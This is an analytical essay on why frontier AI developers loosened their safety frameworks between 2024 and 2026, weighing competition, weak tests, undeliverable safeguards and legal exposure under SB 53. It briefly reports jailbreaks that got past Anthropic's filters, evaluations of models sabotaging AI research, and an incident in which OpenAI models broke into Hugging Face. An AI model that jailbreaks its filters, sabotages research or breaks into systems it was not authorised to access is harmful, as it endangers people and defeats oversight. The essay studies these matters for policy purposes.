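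Habryka doubts that this was much of a success. He estimated that a determined person could jailbreak any model for a particular purpose in about ten hours, a small delay for someone building a biological weapon. Another commenter replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's announced defences did not cover. A member of the team behind the example agreed, but added that the team had later got past the biological filters with roughly 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed. Anthropic's policy probably did produce stronger defences, but these exchanges give little reason to think they would stop a skilled and patient attacker.

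ASL-3 security gave a more mixed result because people inside Anthropic disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded them, and he believes Anthropic probably met this easier standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how quickly data could leave its systems. The work increased the company's capacity for security, but Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many smaller and duller improvements.

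The urgency disappeared with ASL-4, whose goals Karnofsky describes as daunting and abstract. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources, or they could improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slower progress would spare the company from having to meet the standard. A requirement that nobody knows how to meet gives a team little guidance on its immediate work, even if the penalty for missing it is severe.

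Anthropic designed its new roadmap around targets that are difficult but within reach. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system. Outsiders cannot easily tell how ambitious the goal was, because Anthropic chose it and judged the result itself. Still, the team finished early without the threat of a pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that most of the old policy's force came from publicly declared goals that leaders cared about.

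### Whether this is competition under another name

An obvious objection is that this explanation seems to reduce to competition. The old promise was meant to make Anthropic wait when a safeguard was missing, even if the safeguard would take three years. Such a wait is unacceptable because rivals would carry on. Mowshowitz describes the change in much this way, as Anthropic abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous and citing competition as the reason.

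Karnofsky's wording supports the objection. He writes that the measures needed against the strongest states seem incompatible, in the near term, with being a "high-velocity AI development company". A slower company might manage more of them. He also thinks that a company that gave business needs almost no weight against safety would stop being competitive, and that other developers would not copy its practices. One commenter estimated that keeping the weights off internet-connected data centres would mean closing Anthropic's consumer product and losing 99% of its income. That figure is a guess, but the obstacle it describes is lost income rather than a technical barrier. The loss may also shrink. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to automating its own research to get a growing share of a model's value from internal use, which it could more easily keep on an isolated network.

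But the objection goes too far, because competition alone does not explain why Anthropic dropped some requirements and kept others. A company's total loss from a pause is roughly the length of the pause multiplied by the monthly loss. Rivals account for much of the monthly loss, and the difficulty of the safeguard determines the length. A company could therefore keep its promise even in a close race if it could install the safeguard in three weeks, and a three-year wait would be far easier without rivals. Anthropic faced both a long wait and a high monthly loss.

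Karnofsky replies that a promise nobody will keep does harm before it is broken, because it distorts the assessments meant to trigger it. Williams and Freund make a similar case by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, which the company believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

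They acknowledge that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that it might have prompted others to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. Dropping the promise also leaves some of the distortion in place, because Anthropic can still justify a release partly on marginal risk.

The comparison leaves out a narrower promise, in which Anthropic would have kept its commitment to delay only where it could realistically build the safeguard. Anthropic does mention that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

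### What would set this explanation apart

If companies changed their policies mainly because they could not deliver some safeguards alone, they should have kept the thresholds whose safeguards they could deliver and loosened only the others. If weak tests were the main reason, they should also have loosened the lower weapons threshold, because its tests were at least as ambiguous as those for the other thresholds.

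The safeguards mostly fit this explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. For the lower weapons threshold, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends. For automated research, it recommends security at roughly SL4 and controls that even a chief executive could not evade, but the company itself plans to research stronger security, keep detailed logs of AI development, and test its models and defences.

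This explanation fits the promises to delay less well. Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so it could easily have kept a promise to hold back any model that lacked them. It dropped that promise along with the harder ones. It also stopped requiring a written case that it had reduced the risks of a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, although it could easily have written one. The new Risk Reports cover some of the same topics, but Anthropic can publish one without showing that the risk is acceptable. Williams and Freund name other commitments that the company could easily have made and did not, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. A general wish for flexibility explains these choices better than the difficulty of delivering safeguards alone.

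The survival of safeguards that require few resources is weaker evidence against the explanation from competition, because a company in a race could keep them too. A better test will come if SL4 becomes practical. If feasibility was the obstacle, Anthropic would then be expected to move SL4 from its recommendations into its own commitments, even if its rivals do not follow.

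## The explanation from legal exposure

The law might explain why Anthropic dropped promises it could easily have kept, which the difficulty of the safeguards does not explain. In 2023, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. Now it can face a fine, and a prosecutor can prove that it broke a precise promise more easily than a vague one. Developers may have loosened their thresholds so that no court could hold them to exact wording.

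### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks state law. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, according to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

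The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer defines its capability thresholds and how it applies safeguards after assessing a model. It does not set a threshold, name a test or require a pause. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that a developer has to describe how it "approaches" these matters. A California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. That version would have required outside auditors to check whether developers followed their plans, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

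Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval, but if a change is material, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that foresees a conflict can therefore rewrite the threshold before it releases the model. Vague wording is more useful when the company did not foresee the conflict or would rather not publish a justification.

The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. As written, this gives a company that honestly misreads its own framework a defence for saying that it complied, but not for failing to comply. If the framework has several reasonable readings, however, the company can argue that it did comply.

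Two more states will follow on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state had required when Illinois passed the law. Auditors will find it hard to judge whether a developer kept a vague promise, so the audit requirement could push developers towards clearer wording. It could also lead auditors to check only whether the paperwork is complete.

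The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company should define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. California's law has no comparable provision for risk tiers.

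### How strong the incentive is

A rough calculation with invented probabilities gives a sense of scale. The expected penalty per year is

b × v × L

where b is the chance that a company departs from its own threshold, v is the chance that a prosecutor can prove it, and L is the fine. Suppose b is 20%, and v is 80% if the threshold is precise but only 10% if it is vague. With California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the expected penalty is $160,000 for the precise threshold and $20,000 for the vague one. A company that has made deals for $500 billion of computing power would not rewrite its safety policy to save $140,000 a year.

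Under the European maximum, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could pay $300 million, and the gap between the two wordings grows to $42 million a year. But a vague text could itself count against the company in Europe, because the Code calls for measurable tiers. The financial reason to be vague is therefore stronger in Europe than in California, even though developers in California can write almost anything.

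Apart from any fine, an investigation takes up executives' time and can expose internal documents, and an allegation of lawbreaking is unwelcome to a company about to sell shares. These harms are hard to estimate, but they could easily outweigh the California fine.

No public document or testimony shows that a developer loosened a threshold to reduce its legal exposure, so this explanation is an inference from incentives. The closest supporting research is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025), which reached the conclusion in its title by examining what the text of OpenAI's April 2025 framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. But the paper studied the wording and not the motive, and OpenAI adopted that wording before SB 53 became law. Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, and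 legal exposure was not one of them.

The ban on misleading statements suggests a more specific legal motive. If a company promises the public that it will pause while its leaders doubt, as Karnofsky did, that such a policy would make any developer pause for long, the promise might be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Its lawyers would then have good reason to want the promise removed, but so would anyone who thought the company should be honest. That would make it very hard for outsiders to tell whether legal exposure was the motive.

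### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Days later, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

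The disputed clause concerned models that OpenAI uses internally. The Midas Project read it as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model with High cybersecurity capability, in case the model acts deceptively, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the model's system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cybersecurity capability alone was enough to require these safeguards. It said it meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such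 autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear has some support. Long before the dispute, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had interpreted the clause much as the Midas Project later did, but qualified that interpretation with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the text was unclear. After reading the relevant documents, he wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. The clause had been in force for almost ten months, but OpenAI settled its meaning only when it first mattered, and chose the interpretation that required less of the company.

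OpenAI's reading also made compliance depend on long-range autonomy, and the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and no robust way of setting a threshold for it. It relied instead on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, scored the model at 0.88 out of 1 on tests of sabotaging AI research, against 0.66 for its predecessor, though these were short tasks in which the evaluator told the model to do the sabotage. But the model solved none of the challenges in which the security firm Irregular had it plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

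OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two halves of the condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of this autonomy. If OpenAI had used the cautious standard for both, it would have had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and a proxy test is weak support for that claim.

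OpenAI was already monitoring how staff used the model, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on safeguards for internal use would require. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's protections therefore fell short.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces the law. His office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty has followed the complaint. The dispute came up again in July 2026, in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

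The case shows that loose wording can protect a developer after the event, but not that OpenAI chose the wording for that purpose. A company that wanted legal protection could have drafted a better clause than one whose meaning it had to correct in a system card.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance document in addition to their voluntary policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI followed in May 2026, three months after the complaint, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its official framework under California law and its public summary for the EU Code. That document puts OpenAI's lawyers in charge of the process for updating it, whereas the company's Safety Advisory Group oversees the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

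The two OpenAI documents overlap, but they differ in what the company promises to do.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for most risks; none yet for manipulation |
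| Lower biological threshold | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | The same test, as Tier 2 |
| Release | Not at High until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks | Not if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Development | Safeguards required at Critical, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI may approve further work if the remaining risk is acceptable |

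The thresholds are about as firm in the compliance document as in the voluntary one. The compliance document's second cyber tier closely follows the High threshold, but is slightly narrower because it also requires the model to give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The document also covers more kinds of risk and smaller disasters. It includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy was concerned with thousands of deaths.

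The compliance document is looser than the Preparedness Framework about what OpenAI must do once a model crosses a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, reaching a named level triggers a stated duty, while the compliance document attaches no safeguard to any tier. OpenAI commits to apply "appropriate" mitigations and keep the remaining risk acceptable, but it decides what counts as appropriate and acceptable. The document contains no explicit promise to halt development at the top tier.

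Test results also have a limited role. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but the decision rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not commit to doing so again.

The firmest promises in the document are procedural. OpenAI will review the framework at least every 12 months, publish material changes with reasons within 30 days, and consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. Outsiders can check whether it keeps all of these promises. This roughly fits the legal explanation, since a company worried about enforcement would make precise commitments about what it can easily do and vague ones about what might stop a release. But the EU Code and California's law require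 procedures of this kind, so OpenAI could simply be following their requirements.

Critics could check OpenAI's conduct even against this document. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three further breaches in September 2026. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed the later two models under the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

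The outcome may depend on the wording of OpenAI's document, which says that the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is weaker than a promise to assign a tier to every model. But California also requires a large developer to publish, no later than a model's release, a summary of the assessments it made under its framework and their results, and careful wording in the framework cannot remove that duty. If OpenAI assessed its models for loss of control, the law required a summary, and if it did not, it has to explain how that fits with a framework that lists loss of control among its four risks. Any company lawyer would notice that the allegation concerns the most concrete feature of the document.

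Anthropic's compliance document fits the legal explanation less well. The first published version covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as sabotage and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic removed cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy. If it had done so mainly from fear of enforcement, it would have wanted those risks out of the document it is legally required to follow. Once that document existed, SB 53's duty to comply also gave Anthropic much less reason to rewrite the voluntary policy, although the ban on misleading statements still applied to that policy.

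### Lawsuits that do not need a threshold

Vague wording offers little protection once something has gone wrong. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, and Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI the following month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53.

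Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Giving up those profits could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

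Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents got into systems without permission. All five companies were sued even though their safety frameworks differ greatly in precision.

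These suits came too late to have caused the changes of 2024 to early 2026, but they help in judging how sensible the supposed strategy would have been. Loose wording helps a developer in a dispute like the one in February, where nobody had been harmed and the only issue was whether the company had kept its word. After an accident, a prosecutor can rely on both what the company told the public and what it did. A precise safeguard that the company had followed would then be a better defence than a vague one.

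### Developers' calls for binding rules

Developers keep asking for enforceable rules, which is odd if they loosened their promises to escape enforcement. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes AI companies as divided over SB 53 and reports that Anthropic supported the bill early, though it would have preferred a consistent federal approach. SB 53 turns a company's own policy into a legal duty, so Anthropic's support would be strange if its main concern was to avoid such a duty.

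OpenAI went further in September 2026. Its head of global affairs called for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He said OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and he endorsed four more California bills, including some the company had declined to back. He also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, "as required per our preparedness framework". A company trying to limit its legal exposure would not normally publicly describe a voluntary policy as a requirement.

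Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals, in the second part of We Must Pace the Frontier, would bind developers even more tightly. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

But a developer can object to a law that enforces its own threshold and still want one that sets the same threshold for everybody. Suppose two developers each release a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time, and neither has the right safeguards ready. The first company's framework requires those safeguards at a success rate of 10%, and the second's at 50%. Under a law like California's, only the first company has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. It can remove this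 disadvantage by loosening its own threshold or by persuading lawmakers to set one for everybody, and it has reason to do both.

Calls for common rules are therefore weak evidence against the legal explanation. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is stronger evidence against it, because that law does penalise the stricter company. Even so, Anthropic gave up little by supporting the law, because it already published a framework and the law let it choose the contents and change them later.

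Critics also doubt that the companies want strict rules. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford lawyers, auditors and evaluators more easily than new rivals, so costly rules may protect their position. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement made a similar accusation, although many of its signatories want tighter control of AI companies, while Sacks objects to the control itself.

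Lehane's partial answer is that the requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups. This addresses the crudest form of the charge, but companies might still use their influence to get rules they can already meet, or the rules might start to apply to a challenger just as it catches up. Sacks's charge also fits some proposals better than others. A duty to publish a framework places almost no burden on an established developer, but a government power to block training runs could seriously damage Anthropic's own business.

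The details of what developers support are more informative than their support for regulation in general. A company that objected only to being bound alone should accept precise thresholds in a law that covers everyone, while one that wanted to avoid precision would back a law with vague thresholds. Lehane wrote of "shared safety bars" without saying where any of them should be. Amodei specified how long the wait should be, but someone would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last.

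## Whether the timing and the text of the changes fit each explanation

Evidence separates two explanations only if it is likelier under one than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, tells us how far to change our minds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

Suppose a company loosened its framework either mainly because its tests were weak (A) or mainly because of competition (B), and we start out thinking the two equally likely. The company then announces that its tests are weak. The chance of this might be 95% under A and still 80% under B, because the tests really are weak and this is a more respectable reason to give than competition. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises the probability of A from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose instead that we learn the company loosened its tests but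 kept its promise to delay, and that the chance of this is 60% under A and 10% under B. The ratio is 6, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company's stated reasons are weaker evidence than which parts of its framework it loosened, and when.

### What each explanation predicts

Weak tests give a company a reason to loosen the trigger, but not what it must do once the trigger is met. Competition gives it a reason to loosen those requirements instead, because rivals gain from a delay whatever test led to it. If the problem is that no company can deliver the safeguards alone, only the higher thresholds should change. If a company is worried about the law, it should prefer vague wording in any text that a court can enforce.

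| Explanation | What should loosen | What should stay | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | Preset tests and pass marks | Safeguards and the promise to delay | When results become ambiguous |
| Competition | The promise to delay, then costly safeguards | Tests and cheap safeguards | When a required pause comes close |
| Undeliverable safeguards | Safeguards and delay at the higher thresholds | Everything at the lower thresholds | When models approach the higher thresholds |
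| Legal exposure | Exact wording in enforceable texts | Wording that no court can enforce | When a law is likely or in force |

The predictions partly overlap, because a company can avoid a delay without changing its promise. If executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can decide that it has not. A looser trigger is therefore weaker evidence for the first explanation when the people applying it would benefit from finding that the model has not crossed the threshold.

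The next table scores the main revisions on their text alone. "Yes" means a company mostly loosened the parts the explanation predicts. "Partly" means it loosened some of those parts, or loosened others as well.

| Revision | Weak tests | Competition | Undeliverable safeguards | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | Partly | No | Partly |
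| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Meta, April 2026 | Partly | No | No | No |
| xAI, June 2026 | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's October 2024 revision is the best evidence that weak tests drove the changes. The company gave up preset tests, but its promise to delay stayed in place for another sixteen months. It let two executives decide whether a threshold had been crossed, but told them to assume that it had until they were satisfied otherwise. A company looking for a quiet way to escape delays would be unlikely to have added that instruction. The main sign of competition in this version is the wider escape clause.

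Version 3.0 fits the competition explanation best. Weak tests can explain why Anthropic would not name its evaluations in advance, and its inability to deliver some safeguards can explain why security against states became a recommendation. Neither explains why the company also dropped its promise to delay at the lower weapons threshold, where it already had the safeguards. Competition explains this somewhat better, since even a short pause to repair a broken filter helps rivals, though the company would lose little from one.

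The same version contains one sign that lawyers helped write the text. In 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe by numbers of deaths and dollars. In version 3.0, it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. The new wording is vaguer, and Anthropic mentions the law when explaining it. However, a company might also keep its definition separate from a statute's so that the statute doesn't determine the scope of its policy.

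The May 2025 revision does not fit well with the simplest version of the argument about undeliverable safeguards. Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard, which applies at a lower threshold, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers in the same month that it put the standard into effect. If Karnofsky is right that protection against such insiders was unrealistic, a company can be unable to deliver some lower-level safeguards too, and the argument's prediction should depend on how difficult a safeguard is to deliver rather than on its level.

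In July 2026, Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research, on which its remaining promises to delay depend. We would expect this change if Anthropic were responding either to competition or to safeguards it could not deliver. The change is hard to reconcile with the legal exposure explanation, because SB 53 was in force and Anthropic made the wording more exact.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold and extended its reviews to internal use, which none of the four explanations predicts. It faced the same weak tests, rivals and lawmakers as the other developers, so those pressures had not forced every developer to loosen its framework by then.

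### The order of events

| Date | Outside event | Change to a framework |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047; the governor vetoes it on 29 September | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic drops preset tests |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky starts pushing for what becomes version 3.0 | Google DeepMind's second version; xAI's draft |
| March–May 2025 | | Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2; OpenAI's second version |
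| June 2025 | A state working group publishes the report behind SB 53 | |
| September 2025 | Lawmakers narrow SB 53; the governor signs it on 29 September | Google DeepMind's third version |
| December 2025–January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | xAI's new version keeps its pass marks |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex; a watchdog files the first SB 53 complaint; Anthropic's Pentagon dispute peaks | Anthropic 3.0 |
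| April 2026 | | Meta's second version; Anthropic 3.1 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, which owns xAI, lists its shares | xAI drops its pass marks |
| July 2026 | | Anthropic 3.4 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI finds that a model may have reached its Critical threshold | OpenAI announces a rewrite |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |

Anthropic published version 2.0 sixteen days after the veto of SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53. A revision of that size takes longer than sixteen days to write and approve, so Anthropic must have drafted much of it while the bill was pending, and fear of the bill could have influenced the wording. But the veto removed the immediate legal reason for the change, and Anthropic went ahead anyway. The timing is consistent with the legal explanation but gives it little support.

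The origin of version 3.0 fits that explanation worse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy four months before the group published those recommendations. He can hardly have been responding to the details of a law that did not yet exist, although SB 1047 had already shown that California might write one.

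According to the same analysis, lawmakers also weakened SB 53 as they worked on it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for independent audits. If fear of enforcement had driven the changes, developers should have loosened their policies while the harsher version was under discussion. Anthropic instead left its policy unchanged from May 2025 until February 2026, and supported the bill.

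Karnofsky began arguing for the change three months before May 2025, the earliest date of his main example of the grey zone. This is also a problem for the explanation that weak tests led to version 3.0. His worry about the higher thresholds fits the timing better, because it was already well known that model weights are hard to protect from states.

One adviser began to argue for a change a year before the chief executive and the board agreed to it, so the date he began does not explain why they agreed. In March 2025, a month after he began, Anthropic was still adding higher thresholds to its policy. Other developments over the next eleven months, such as stronger rivals, new legal duties and more confusing test results, could have persuaded the chief executive and the board.

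On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower AI research threshold, and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like". This statement is direct evidence about the test results, and its timing fits the first explanation. But Anthropic had also promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The weakness of the tests therefore did not force the company to abolish the threshold.

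Two other events in February 2026 could have affected when version 3.0 was published, but neither can have prompted the rewrite, which had been under way for about a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex nineteen days before version 3.0, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon peaked the week version 3.0 came out.

Such coincidences are also common. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that xAI, under its new name, released that model only a month after its previous flagship. Suppose twelve notable events a year, such as rival releases, funding rounds and votes on bills, fall at random. The chance that at least one lands within two weeks of a given date, before or after, is

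1 − e^(−12 × 28/365) ≈ 60%

Anyone who looks for a suspicious event near a revision will usually find one. Timing is especially weak evidence for the commercial explanation, because a company that is nearly always raising money or preparing to will revise its policy near a funding round whatever its reasons.

It is also unclear whether a share sale pushes a company toward caution or away from it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose when it held back its next model soon after its share sale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) put the delay at six weeks, or longer if Dario Amodei was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic could not have been sure how investors would react, so the decision still carried a risk. But if investors reward a short delay,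 a company may sacrifice nothing by delaying, and loosening its promises may not please the market.

OpenAI does not appear to have rewritten its framework to escape a threshold, although its rewrite has the most suspicious timing. The company announced it on the same day that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model had met the threshold under the existing framework, and four weeks later the company was still working on the rules for its new approach. A company that wanted to escape the threshold would have finished the rewrite first and assessed the model under the new rules.

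The safeguards that OpenAI announced alongside the rewrite also required a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The timing fits OpenAI nearing a higher threshold, as the argument from undeliverable safeguards predicts, but OpenAI was adding protections rather than removing them. The Hugging Face breach, which exposed gaps in the old rules, is a simpler explanation.

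The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI was already changing who assessed severe risks before it announced that Astra might have reached the threshold, and we should attribute less of the rewrite to that model.

### Where fixed numbers lasted longest

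xAI, the company behind the Grok models, and Meta did not follow the same path as Anthropic. In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. If xAI could use fixed numbers, perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI gave up on them too easily.

xAI at first considered a score on a test of dangerous knowledge. The table of benchmarks in xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, gives 15% on a virology test as an example of a threshold, against 22.1% for expert virologists. The company left the actual figure blank. It would have run into trouble quickly, since OpenAI's models were all beating the experts by early 2026.

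In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) still listed the virology test but attached no pass mark to it. It instead required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. This test compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

Neither number measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The first measures how well xAI's training and filters block requests, and the second measures a tendency to lie. Setting a pass mark for these is much easier because a tester can count answers. But they don't improve on the test that Anthropic could not make work, which had to establish how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards.

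The marks also put little burden on xAI. If Grok answered too many restricted questions, xAI could tighten the filter and test again without stopping training. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework but did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. Even a model that passed could still allow considerable misuse. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

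The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the honesty mark more harshly, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It also objects that xAI explained away a coding model's result on the test, although the company's pass mark had no exceptions. xAI kept the numbers because they had few consequences. Amazon's preset rule for uplift likewise led to extra training and filters, not a long pause.

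xAI (2026) then removed both marks from the version that took effect on 30 June. The company now decides whether risks are acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable its tests were. It refers to risk tiers without defining them. At the same time it widened the consequence, because it now promises to continue development, as well as release, only if it judges the risks acceptable.

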